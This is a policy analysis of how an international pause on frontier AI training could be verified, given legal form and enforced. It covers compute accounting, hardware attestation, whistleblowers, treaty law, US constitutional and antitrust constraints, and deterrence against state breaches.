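Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. To check this, a data centre would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample in a facility that both sides trust. If the results match, the chips probably did the recorded work. A small sample can be enough. If an operator has falsified 1% of its entries, and rerunning a false entry always exposes it, checking 300 random entries will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. However, researchers are still developing tests that can detect a well-forged entry, and no trusted facility exists. The records also contain companies' most valuable secrets, including their models and code.

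Inspectors would then add up the declared jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done, using power meters and other sensors. Whatever they can't account for might have gone into a secret training run. For a data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, small errors matter a great deal:

| Chip time unaccounted for | Equivalent number of chips | FLOP in one year | Multiple of MIRI's $10^{24}$ limit |
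|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | $6.3\times10^{25}$ | 63 |
| 1% | 1,000 | $1.3\times10^{25}$ | 13 |
| 0.1% | 100 | $1.3\times10^{24}$ | 1.3 |

Inspectors would have to account for all but 0.08% of the chips' time to rule out a run at MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues expect sensors to suit agreements under which a small undeclared share doesn't matter much, and they designed their whole scheme for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. But about 325 chips could finish the smallest run MIRI would forbid in three months. MIRI's limit, the strictest proposed, is therefore well below what some of the most developed verification proposals are designed to detect.

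Scher and Thiergart suggest a way round this that relies less on measurement. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but couldn't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. This needs only existing networking equipment and physical checks, and inspectors would never see the code. The restrictions would hamper legitimate work with images and video. The groups would also have to be small enough for the treaty's limit, because 128 H100s can perform $10^{24}$ operations in about seven months.

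### Hardware that reports on itself

Much of the recent research aims to confirm what chips are doing without showing anyone the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device called a network tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but an auditor can later demand the original, confirm that it matches the hash and have a sealed facility check whether it complies with the treaty.

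Network taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, according to Cankaya's *Research Note*, but taps on the much heavier traffic inside are harder to build. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a fuller design, in which each side reruns selected jobs on computers it trusts and compares the results, so that neither side needs to trust the other's chips.

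These systems are at an early stage. In June the post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* invited readers to find flaws in the design on paper, before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system the company is building to rerun jobs, and recommends combining such tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

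Chips could also supply evidence. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other, and the chip signs the result. With both, a chip could certify which code and data produced a model. This would give inspectors a clearer view than any other method while exposing little beyond the certificate. Some AI chips already have these features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted them with Anthropic.

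The security features built into AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Replacing insecure chips would be slow, and replacing 4 million H100s at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither China nor the United States could be sure what the other's chips do. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. Cankaya's design avoids this problem because it doesn't need trusted AI chips.

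It is easier to verify where a chip is than what it is computing. A chip can answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows the farthest it could be from each one. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This could confirm that a chip is still in roughly the right region without revealing which building it is in. The chip's secret identifying key would need good protection, because another device with the key could answer in its place.

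### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large projects involve many people who might report them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each person on a forbidden project had a 1% chance each year of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. The real chances would be lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. But as AI takes over research work, fewer people will be needed on a project, so inspectors will be less likely to learn of it from someone inside.

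Inspectors could start using whistleblowers and staff interviews almost at once. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than \$2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviews needn't expose much sensitive information if the parties agree on a narrow list of questions. Lie detectors would add little because scientists have not established that they are reliable, although the CIA requires its staff to take lie detector tests.

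Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about an early agreement if governments grant enough access. The two views are compatible because governments can verify compliance soon if they allow access to their buildings, or less intrusively if they wait for better equipment.

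### Checking a ban on research

MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training, and the research restrictions would be much harder for inspectors to check. Scher cites a 2025 analysis which found that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so people could obey its chip rules completely and still have enough hardware for much of this research. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

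The later stages of secret research are easier to notice because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need far more chips to find out which. Inspectors could also check training runs on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. These checks would not find the secret research, but they would prevent the researchers from using their discovery on most of the world's chips.

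Scher's paper lists 28 possible measures. For laboratories that declare themselves, these include advance registration of research plans and resident auditors, like those the US nuclear regulator has kept at power plants since 1978. An AI system could also read all of a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations. This would protect trade secrets, but it would work only if the laboratory couldn't fool the system. Laboratories could also regularly submit statements that they were doing no forbidden research, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. A competent cheat could still arrange false statements, but more people would have to lie.

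Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the main defence against secret projects. Inspectors might also get the right to search suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request such a search of another member, which is not allowed to refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

The law itself might deter much of the banned research, since most people and companies avoid serious crimes even when detection is uncertain. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a compute limit that now loosens 216-fold in three years would loosen by only 6% to 70% over the same period. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it covers the total effort of everyone affected, so a single government project protected from prosecution could still make substantial progress.

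For now, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and a well-staffed inspectorate could keep track of them. AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and harder to find, although fewer people would object to inspectors recording everything the systems did. Once AI can do the research alone, a secret project would need only chips, and Scher already considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. A research ban would therefore be easier to verify if it began before then. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI may reach that point soon.

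A research ban would also give governments tools they could use against their critics. Sting operations, searches of scientists' files and software that monitors their computers could all suppress legitimate work. Scher acknowledges this danger and notes that it is small for whistleblower programmes.

### How much access a deal needs

States often refuse inspections even when they intend to comply. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which War on the Rocks summarised in August 2026. The access that shows a rival that a state is complying can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Let $n_A$ be the least that country A must see of country B to feel safe, and $m_A$ the most that A can safely show. A deal is possible only if

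$$n_A \le m_B \quad\text{and}\quad n_B \le m_A.$$

A small difference over the number of inspections can prevent agreement, as in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

New START inspections covered only some of the US and Russian nuclear forces, as IPG-Journal describes. That was tolerable because each side had so many warheads that a few hidden ones would have changed little. Someone who believes that one secret AI project could be fatal would need far more access. The risk case therefore affects how much verification a treaty needs. The more dangerous a single breakout would be, the larger $n$ becomes, while military reliance on AI makes $m$ smaller.

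In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add two properties of the technology itself: how easily an outsider can distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, fixed and used for little besides missiles, so satellites can monitor it. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system.

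AI data centres are as visible as missile silos, but one cluster may serve customers, scientists and spies in the same week. Treaty designers can make these different uses somewhat easier to tell apart. If factories made inference-only chips, as in the hardwired pause, inspectors could look for physical differences between those chips and ones that can train models. Governments could also keep AI chips away from military bases, which Harack and colleagues recommend doing now. A ban on all new training is easier to verify than a cap on its size. The conditional treaty's rule that training must be safe is harder to verify than either, because auditors would have to study the model itself. That treaty may be the easiest for an undecided government to sign, but it may also require the government to reveal the most.

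### Whether better analysis helps

New technology might ease this problem by letting inspectors learn more from less access, but Daley argues in the War on the Rocks article that it also makes the problem worse. The same analysis that detects a forbidden training run can extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. Regular totals of chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures may show how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, this data might reveal how fast the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. A rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

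The risk of exposing secrets is a serious objection to any system that sends inspectors detailed measurements, but a much weaker one when they receive almost nothing. Suppose a sealed facility reports only "pass" or "fail" for each of 100 data centres every week. The inspecting state receives 5,200 bits a year, about as much information as a short paragraph, and no analyst could reconstruct a training method from that. In the design with network taps, the operator keeps the original records and the inspectors hold only hashes, so later AI systems would have little to analyse. Harack (2026) similarly argues in *AI Verification* that new tools can make AI rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets.

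Some of the unwanted inference would happen even without a treaty, because rivals already study satellite images and each other's power stations and job advertisements. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection does a state no further harm if foreign intelligence agencies already know what it would reveal. Better analysis could therefore make some inspections easier to accept, because they would expose fewer secrets.

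But a sealed system needs a way to handle doubtful results. If 1% of the year's 5,200 weekly tests wrongly report a failure, inspectors get 52 false alarms, and each could lead to a demand to see the records behind it. Ignoring the alarms would protect secrets but let cheats through. Domestic opponents of the treaty could use either choice to attack it.

Daley proposes that drafters require "filterability", meaning that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what the inspectors collect, keep and pass on. Daley accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Most of the methods that come closest to meeting the requirement are still designs. Cameras, power readings, interviews and visits are available now, but they reveal the most information that inspectors don't need. Daley's argument therefore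 applies most strongly to a pause that begins soon.

Even good filtering might not produce trust. According to IPG-Journal, Huawei agreed in 2018 to let British security authorities examine its technology, and set up a centre in Brussels to make its source code available, but many European countries still refused its 5G equipment for political reasons. The journal concludes that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to AI arms control than any technical problem. The comparison is a little unfair, since those countries could buy 5G equipment from another supplier, while a government that wants China to pause has to deal with China.

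## Legal form, ratification and authority over companies

International agreements bind states, but private companies own most AI chips and run most of the training. A pause therefore has to bind governments, which then have to bind the companies. Four days after Amodei's first pacing essay, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders require urgent international legal work. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. Working urgently is difficult for lawyers because the most binding agreements usually take the longest to make.

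### Treaties, frameworks, promises and standards

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. MIRI's draft puts the limits, inspections and council all in one treaty, so governments have to agree on nearly everything before any of it takes effect.

In a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and a forum for meeting. They leave the harder question of limits to later protocols, which are separate treaties that each state may join or refuse. The Vienna Convention of 1985, on the ozone layer, contained no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them two and a half years later. Climate negotiators copied the method with much less success. They adopted their framework convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

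Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have proposed a framework convention for AI, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. Under it, only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. The two levels are qualitative, so a protocol would still have to define them. A pause might still come in time to be useful if that took two and a half years, as it did for ozone, but almost certainly not if it took thirteen.

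A political commitment is a promise that its makers don't intend to be legally binding, but it can still be detailed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and it set exact limits on centrifuges and gave international inspectors extensive access.

Many political commitments are much vaguer. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts how UN experts first met in 2004 to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace, and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. The talks then deadlocked and split into two rival groups, although both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. The article credits the norms with building habits of consultation, but warns that AI changes too fast for a process that takes a decade. It recommends combining several instruments, with binding national law where the frontier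 laboratories are and nuclear-style verification only for the most capable systems.

The fourth option is an international standards body. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development (Trager 2026, in Foreign Affairs, 3 December). He proposes a body modelled mainly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

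The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration rather than a treaty. Its members assess whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, but don't inspect banks themselves. They put countries that fail on a grey list or a blacklist. Banks then avoid blacklisted countries, because a bank that mishandles a risky client can face billions of dollars in fines and lose its access to dollar payments. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

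In Trager's version, ministers or heads of government would found the AI body by declaration, perhaps within months. Its members would agree on standards and write them into national law. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body would certify countries that meet the standards, and members would trade AI technology only with those countries. If a country was not certified, the Netherlands could withhold chip-printing machines, Germany optics, and South Korea memory chips.

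Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed certifying jurisdictions in this way, drawing on the FATF and the bodies that govern aviation and shipping. In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman also prefers the comparison with finance to the one with nuclear weapons, because states developed nuclear weapons at identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

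Trager points out that anyone can check whether a country has adopted a standard, because laws are public. It is harder to check whether companies obey the law, and for that Trager would use data from cloud providers and information-sharing deals with developers. The FATF found that reading laws was not enough. Since 2013 its assessors have also judged whether the laws work, which involves visiting the country and interviewing regulators and banks.

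The FATF's record with great powers is also mixed. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership. Congress didn't pass a law to address the problem until 2021, yet the United States was on neither list during those years. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. Listing the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for a pause, would be even harder than listing Russia.

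Members could write a compute cap into the standards, and the 2023 proposal already included a compute threshold. But the method relies on judging how well governments regulate companies, so it does little to constrain a government that trains a model itself. Trager presents the body as a foundation for later measures, which seems right because it could get national licensing laws in place before anyone agrees to a pause.

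### "Believe", "should" and "shall"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, its four layers are internal controls on each model, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

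In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin judges the Accord by the legal requirements for agreements negotiated by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) and concludes that it falls short. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin used to negotiate these legally binding agreements as deputy director of CFIUS, which can require a company to change how it operates if a foreign investment threatens national security.

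The central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin notes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had breached a clause worded that way. Suppose the sentence on auditors instead read, "By 1 March, each company shall give an auditor from the agreed list access to every training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP." On 2 March, anyone with access to the facts could say whether a company had complied. The date, the compute threshold and the list of auditors make compliance checkable as much as the word "shall" does.

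The Accord also does poorly on the other tests. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so a company could comply without doing anything new. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* complained that the text leaves "alignment" undefined, sets no consequences for breaches and omits pacing. No federal agency supervises the Accord.

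Martin finds one firm promise in the Accord, that the companies "will meet regularly" to set standards. The Accord also states that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. That could be its most useful feature, since Congress would have a list of duties that the largest developers had already endorsed. But the signatories of such pledges change. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* named seven in 2023, including Amazon and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the 2026 meeting but did not sign.

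Replacing "should" with "shall" would not have made the Accord binding by itself. CFIUS can enforce its agreements because Congress gave it that power. Martin would accept either "will" or "shall", but British and American treaty lawyers use "shall" in treaties and often use "will" in documents they want to keep non-binding. A pause treaty full of "will" would therefore invite an argument about whether it was a treaty.

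One verb can also decide which politicians have to approve an agreement. On the last day of the Paris climate talks in 2015, American negotiators noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets, where they had expected "should". The Obama administration thought "shall" would oblige it to ask the Senate for consent, which it had no hope of getting, so the organisers changed the word back and called it a technical correction.

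### Getting an agreement through Washington

The US Constitution allows the president to make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty. American presidents have other ways to make international agreements, and now use them far more often:

| Route | Who must approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of voting senators | Chemical Weapons Convention, approved 74 to 26 in 1997 |
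| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses | SALT I interim agreement on missiles, 1972 |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The 1981 deal that freed American hostages in Iran |
| Political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

The Senate's two-thirds requirement is hard to meet even for agreements with broad support. The Senate approved New START with six votes to spare in 2010 and the Kigali Amendment with five in 2022. It rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999.

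A congressional-executive agreement may not be much easier to approve than a treaty. Senators can usually delay a bill indefinitely unless 60 of them vote to end debate, so this route needs at most seven fewer Senate votes, and the bill must also pass the House. It becomes easier if Congress promises in advance to hold a quick vote without amendments, as it has often done for trade deals. This route also suits a pause because one bill can both approve the agreement and impose its rules on companies.

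A US president acting alone can promise only what existing law and the president's constitutional powers allow. A 1961 law bars the president from agreeing to limit US armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether a commercial language model is an armament, but it would be hard to argue that the law doesn't apply to a cap that covers the Pentagon's own AI.

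Presidents also have limited power over companies at home. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to order developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, but reporting a run is a much smaller burden than cancelling it. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

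Even a treaty the Senate has consented to may have no effect inside the United States. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had never been told of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

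In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The United States had an international duty to obey the international court's ruling, but the treaties behind that duty were not self-executing, so American courts could not apply them until Congress passed a law. The president could not substitute an order for that law. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the justices read as a promise of future action by governments, unlike a command such as "shall".

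A pause treaty could state that it is self-executing in the United States, but lawyers widely accept that a treaty can't create federal crimes or spend public money on its own. Congress would need to pass an implementing act to punish a company for a forbidden training run or to pay inspectors. Without one, the United States could join the pause but have no way to stop OpenAI from breaking it, and OpenAI's violation would put the country in breach under international law.

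### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for regulating private conduct, because it covers a large civilian industry as well as armies. It requires each member state to forbid everyone on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back this ban with criminal law.

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. Regulations for companies followed at the end of 1999, and international inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in 2000. The three-year delay did little harm with chemicals, but if AI training became six times as efficient each year, a fixed compute limit would in effect loosen about 15-fold in the 18 months between ratification and the act, and more than 200-fold by the first inspection. Congress could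 avoid such a delay by passing the implementing act before the president ratifies an AI treaty.

The 1998 act makes it a crime for any person to develop, possess or use a chemical weapon. It also requires the government to ask for the owner's consent before inspectors enter private premises. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials get an administrative warrant, which they can justify with a neutral inspection plan. For a search based on another country's accusation, they need a criminal warrant and probable cause, meaning specific grounds to suspect a violation.

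Two American conditions on chemical weapons inspections would do serious damage if Congress copied them into an AI law. The first lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If the United States kept that power under a pause treaty, China would want it too, and each could block inspections of the laboratories that most worried the other. The second, which the Senate insisted on, bars chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis. An equivalent ban on sending training records abroad would rule out using them to rerun training at a shared facility in another country. Verification designers would have to put a trusted facility on each side's territory.

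*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows how the courts might read such a law. After Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant, she spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on one thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons act, whose definition of a chemical weapon covered almost any chemical that can hurt someone.

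All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six of them held that states normally deal with local crimes like this one, and that Congress must say so clearly if it wants a law implementing a treaty to cover them. They left in place *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision that lets Congress pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even on subjects it could not otherwise reach. The other three justices would have decided the case on constitutional grounds, and two of them wanted to narrow Congress's power to implement treaties.

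Unlike the doorknob poisoning in Bond, a large training run is interstate business on a huge scale, and Congress can regulate it with or without a treaty. The decision matters for the smallest cases. Under MIRI's thresholds, a student with 16 rented chips could need a permit, and a gaming café could be a covered cluster. A judge might doubt that Congress meant a superintelligence treaty to apply to either, so the act should name small private clusters explicitly.

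### Inspections, research and idle chips

The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution's protections for individuals. MIRI's proposed halt would raise legal questions under at least three of those protections.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects. The Court exempts industries with a long history of close regulation, but in 2015 it counted only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Data centres don't have that history, so Congress would probably have to provide for warrants. Warrants are easy to get for a planned inspection, but they take time, which is a problem if a breakout takes only days. A licence that required owners to accept cameras and resident inspectors would avoid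 repeated warrants, although companies would surely challenge it in court.

Restrictions on research raise First Amendment questions, and the answers depend largely on whether a law regulates conduct, such as running a training experiment, or speech, such as publishing an algorithm. Running an experiment is conduct even if its purpose is to learn something. Federal appeals judges have treated computer source code as protected expression, and courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance.

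In the nearest precedent, a federal judge in 1979 blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge relied on a law that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produces it. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. No comparable law exists for AI, and an algorithm that also improves medical software would be harder to suppress than a bomb design. MIRI's ban is therefore easier to defend legally where it stops experiments than where it would stop researchers from sharing ideas.

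Plan A would make companies publish nearly all their research. The US Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so companies could demand payment for the secrets they had to give up.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Suppose a pause idles a million chips that cost \$30,000 each and have a useful life of five years. After two idle years, their owners would have lost two-fifths of \$30 billion, or \$12 billion, before counting lost profits.

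The government would almost certainly have to pay that money if officials seized or destroyed the chips. If it only restricted what owners could do with them, the owners would have a weaker claim. In 1942 federal officials closed many gold mines to free equipment and workers for the war, and the Supreme Court later held that this was not a taking that required compensation. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking and that such cases should be assessed individually. Most pause designs would also let companies keep using their chips to run approved models, so the chips would retain much of their value.

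Congress could still choose to compensate companies, which would give the industry less reason to fight the treaty. One model is the 1998 act, which lets companies sue the US government for property that international inspectors take.

### When companies agree to slow down together

A treaty may take years, so some people would prefer the companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. It specified "lawful" because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, including agreements between rivals to delay better products. A company faces fines of up to \$100 million for a criminal violation, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

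Safety is a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that people who think otherwise in their own industry should ask Congress for an exemption. European officials take a similar view of agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI companies would be holding back a technology that may endanger people, rather than one that protects them, but a court might not give that difference much weight.

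Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that laboratories can cooperate on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the Accord could be read as a hint that federal enforcers would tolerate such cooperation. A company would be unwise to rely on that hint. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, ruling that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal. State governments and private customers can also sue, regardless of the White House's position. Not all federal enforcers are sympathetic to the laboratories. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has called their safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors.

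Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable for a private deal, since four or five leading companies would be setting terms for the rest of the industry. Sharing test methods and incident reports carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to train larger models before a set date. A pause of that kind needs an antitrust exemption from Congress or, better, a law that orders each company to stop. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, so a pause treaty with an implementing act would largely remove the antitrust problem.

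### China and the European Union

China would have less trouble imposing a pause on its companies. The standing committee of its legislature ratifies important treaties, and the government can then issue regulations. It issued regulations on chemical weapons in 1995, two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. According to the Indian Express, Beijing already regulates AI tightly at home through algorithm registries, rules for generative AI and mandatory labels. A Chinese company is also unlikely to persuade a court to strike down a national security rule. Foreign governments would worry more about whether Beijing was applying the rules to its own projects, and China has few independent courts or newspapers through which they could find out.

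The European Union can bind companies directly, because its regulations apply in every member state without further national laws. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. But it regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a ban on training would need new legislation. The AI Act took more than three years to pass. It also exempts military and national security uses, which remain the responsibility of member states, so a pause that covered a French defence laboratory would need France's agreement as well as the Union's.

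## Breaches, non-member states and enforcement

A pause treaty may face three situations: a member secretly trains a forbidden model, a member announces that it is resuming training, or a government never signs. Better inspections help only with secret training, because an announced breach is already known and a non-member has no duty to let inspectors in. Under international law, the other parties gain rights against a member that breaks the treaty, whether secretly or openly, but not against a non-member, because it never agreed to the treaty's terms.

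### Responding to a party that breaks the treaty

Scher and colleagues would give an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unconvincing, the Executive Council can order a search, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the party give up chips or call for sanctions.

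The timetable is quick, but the Council can order a search only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a search of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested search goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A pause treaty could copy that rule.

If the treaty's own procedure fails, the parties can fall back on general international law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a party commits a material breach if it unlawfully repudiates a treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. An open breakout or a secret training run at ten times the limit would qualify, but submitting a chip inventory late probably wouldn't. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

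Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a treaty with many parties commits a material breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. One party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This second rule fits a pause, since a state has little reason to hold back while its rival trains frontier models. But the suspending party must normally give three months' notice, and an objection can lead to a further year of talks. The notice can be shorter only in cases of "special urgency", so drafters who expect a breakout to take days should write a faster rule into the treaty.

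A worse flaw of suspension is that it frees the compliant party to start training too. In most arms treaties, that prospect helps deter violations. But if the danger is loss of control, suspension adds a second dangerous project to the first, and a government that believes this can't threaten suspension very convincingly.

Countermeasures let a state respond to a breach without breaking the pause itself, because it can break a different obligation instead. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). China could, for example, stop honouring part of a trade agreement with the United States until the United States shut down a secret training run. China would first have to call on the United States to comply and offer to negotiate, unless it needed to act urgently to protect its rights. The response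 must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it must not involve armed force. Only an injured state clearly has this right, but every party counts as injured when a breach radically changes the position of them all.

Hackers who temporarily cut a data centre's network connection might stay within these limits. Destroying the chips, as the Stuxnet worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges, would be irreversible and would probably count as force.

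The UN Security Council has stronger powers. Under the UN Charter, it can order sanctions or authorise force against a threat to the peace, and its decisions bind every UN member, including those outside the treaty. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, even one aimed at itself. The Council could therefore act against a smaller state but not against the United States or China.

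The 2015 Iran deal was designed so that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions on the condition that they would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-performance unless it voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. A pause treaty could use the same mechanism if the United States and China were willing to accept, in advance, sanctions that they could not later block.

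### When the threat of punishment is enough

Suppose a government is considering a secret training run. The other parties have a chance $p$ of catching it in time to stop it. The government gains $G$ if they miss it and loses $L$ if they catch it. Cheating doesn't pay when

$$pL > (1-p)G, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{G}{L} < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Chance of catching the cheat | Cheating doesn't pay if the gain is less than |
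|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 times the loss |
| 50% | 1 times the loss |
| 90% | 9 times the loss |
| 99% | 99 times the loss |

These figures assume that the others stop every project they find. If they stop only a share $r$, the condition becomes $pL > (1-pr)G$. With $p$ at 90% and $r$ at 50%, the gain must be less than 1.6 times the loss, instead of nine times. In an open breakout $p$ is 100%, so deterrence depends entirely on the size of the penalty and the chance of stopping the project.

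Penalties may not deter a government that expects a decisive lead. If it thinks superintelligence would bring permanent military dominance, it might value that dominance at 100 times the penalty, and other parties would need a better than 99% chance of catching it to deter it. Once dominant, it could also ignore sanctions imposed along the way.

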